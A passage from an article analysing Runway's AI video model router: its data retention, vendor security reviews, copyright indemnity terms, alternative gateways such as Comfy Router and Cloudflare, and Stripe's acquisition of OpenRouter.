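Runway advertises "support for zero-data retention", meaning that the customer's material need not be stored after processing. This may not be the default, so the customer should ask for it in writing and check that it applies to every model on the allow list. When an enterprise contract ends, the customer has 30 days to request an export of its content. After that, Runway deletes the content under its own retention policies unless the law prevents this.

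Runway reviews the security of each outside model provider, checks its certifications and requires contractual data protection. It reassesses critical vendors at least once a year, and its SOC 2 audit covers these controls. New providers go through the review too, though a year between reassessments is long for a platform that added 32 models in three months. Customers can sign up for notices of changes to the list of data processors.

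### Who pays if a clip brings a copyright claim?

Runway's enterprise indemnity, which covers legal costs and damages, includes outside models, according to the company's FAQ. The contract also defines the service as including third-party models unless an order says otherwise. The general limit on liability doesn't apply to the indemnity, which fits the chief revenue officer's promise that it is "uncapped".

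The scope of the indemnity is less clear. Runway promises to defend a customer against a claim that "the Services" infringe someone's intellectual property, but the customer promises to defend Runway against claims about "Customer Content", which includes generated outputs.

If an illustrator sues a shop because ByteDance trained Seedance on the illustrator's drawings, Runway should defend the shop, since that looks like a claim about the service. If the shop uploaded a photo it had no right to use, the shop is responsible. A harder case is a clip that resembles a famous cartoon character the shop didn't ask for. The clip is Customer Content, so the shop may have to defend Runway. The shop could argue that the model caused the infringement, and the contract doesn't clearly settle the question.

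Runway tells buyers in its AWS listing that generated output "is covered by IP indemnification for commercial use". An enterprise customer may not be able to rely on this, because the contract excludes remedies based on statements outside it. An order's terms override the general terms, so a company that expects protection for its clips would be safer having it written into the order.

Automatic access to new models could also leave customers without indemnity. Runway offers none for services it labels beta or preview. If it released a new model under such a label and made it available to the router, a customer with a deny list could start using the model without noticing that it isn't covered.

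### The alternatives in December 2026

A customer can avoid Runway's ranking by buying directly from the companies that make the models. This may be cheaper for some models, and the customer always knows which company receives its data. Buying directly also requires extra contracts, security reviews and code, which is reasonable for a company that uses two models but becomes a burden with ten.

Gateways give customers access to many models through one account but leave the choice of model to them. Examples are fal, which hosts other companies' models, and Comfy Router, from the company behind the image and video tool ComfyUI. Despite its name, Comfy Router doesn't choose a model. According to Comfy's *Run a partner model synchronously by canonical model ID*, the developer names the model and writes the request in the model maker's format, and the service forwards the request unchanged.

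Using each maker's own request format keeps features that a common format loses, such as Seedance 2.5's 30 reference images. It also makes the router easy to leave, because the same request works with the maker's own API at a different address. But switching to another maker's model may require a different request.

In August, Comfy Router was still being rolled out and most developers couldn't use it yet. Comfy designed its catalogue to show developers, before they send a prompt, whether they will be charged if the model refuses it. Developers using Runway's router would benefit from the same information.

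Runway claims in the AWS listing that its own models are not available through any other API. This is wrong for at least one of them, since Cloudflare offers Gen-4.5, Runway's newest text-to-video model, through its gateway. Customers can therefore use that model without Runway Dev.

Customers who want automatic choice have fewer options. VideoGenAI advertised it before Runway did, but offered less control over the rules. A customer who only wants the lowest price could write a small router that looks up the price of each suitable model and requests the cheapest. The customer would have to keep the prices and model limits up to date, but the ranking would not be hidden.

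### What Stripe agreed to pay for OpenRouter

Investors think selling access to many companies' models can be a very valuable business. On 24 July, the day after Runway launched its router, *Stripe in talks to buy OpenRouter for about $10bn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the payments company was negotiating to buy OpenRouter, which resells access to more than 400 models. The price under discussion was about $10 billion, compared with OpenRouter's valuation of $1.3 billion in May.

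Stripe confirmed the deal on 19 August without disclosing a price. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cited reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Fortune's earlier report, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), gave a minimum of $7 billion. Even that is well above the $5.3 billion at which investors reportedly valued Runway in February.

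The $8 billion price is weak evidence of the value of choosing models automatically. OpenRouter calls itself a marketplace and gateway, and Stripe was also buying its traffic of more than ten trillion tokens a day and its community of over ten million developers and companies. OpenRouter's automatic router also did poorly in LLMRouterBench. The business may not keep its value, since *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that it could become a commodity.

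In its announcement of the deal, OpenRouter (2026) promised to keep offering every model "on equal footing". Stripe's main business is payments, so it has less reason than Runway to favour a model of its own. But a reseller can earn more from some models than from others even if it makes none of them, so OpenRouter's customers also have to watch for favouritism.
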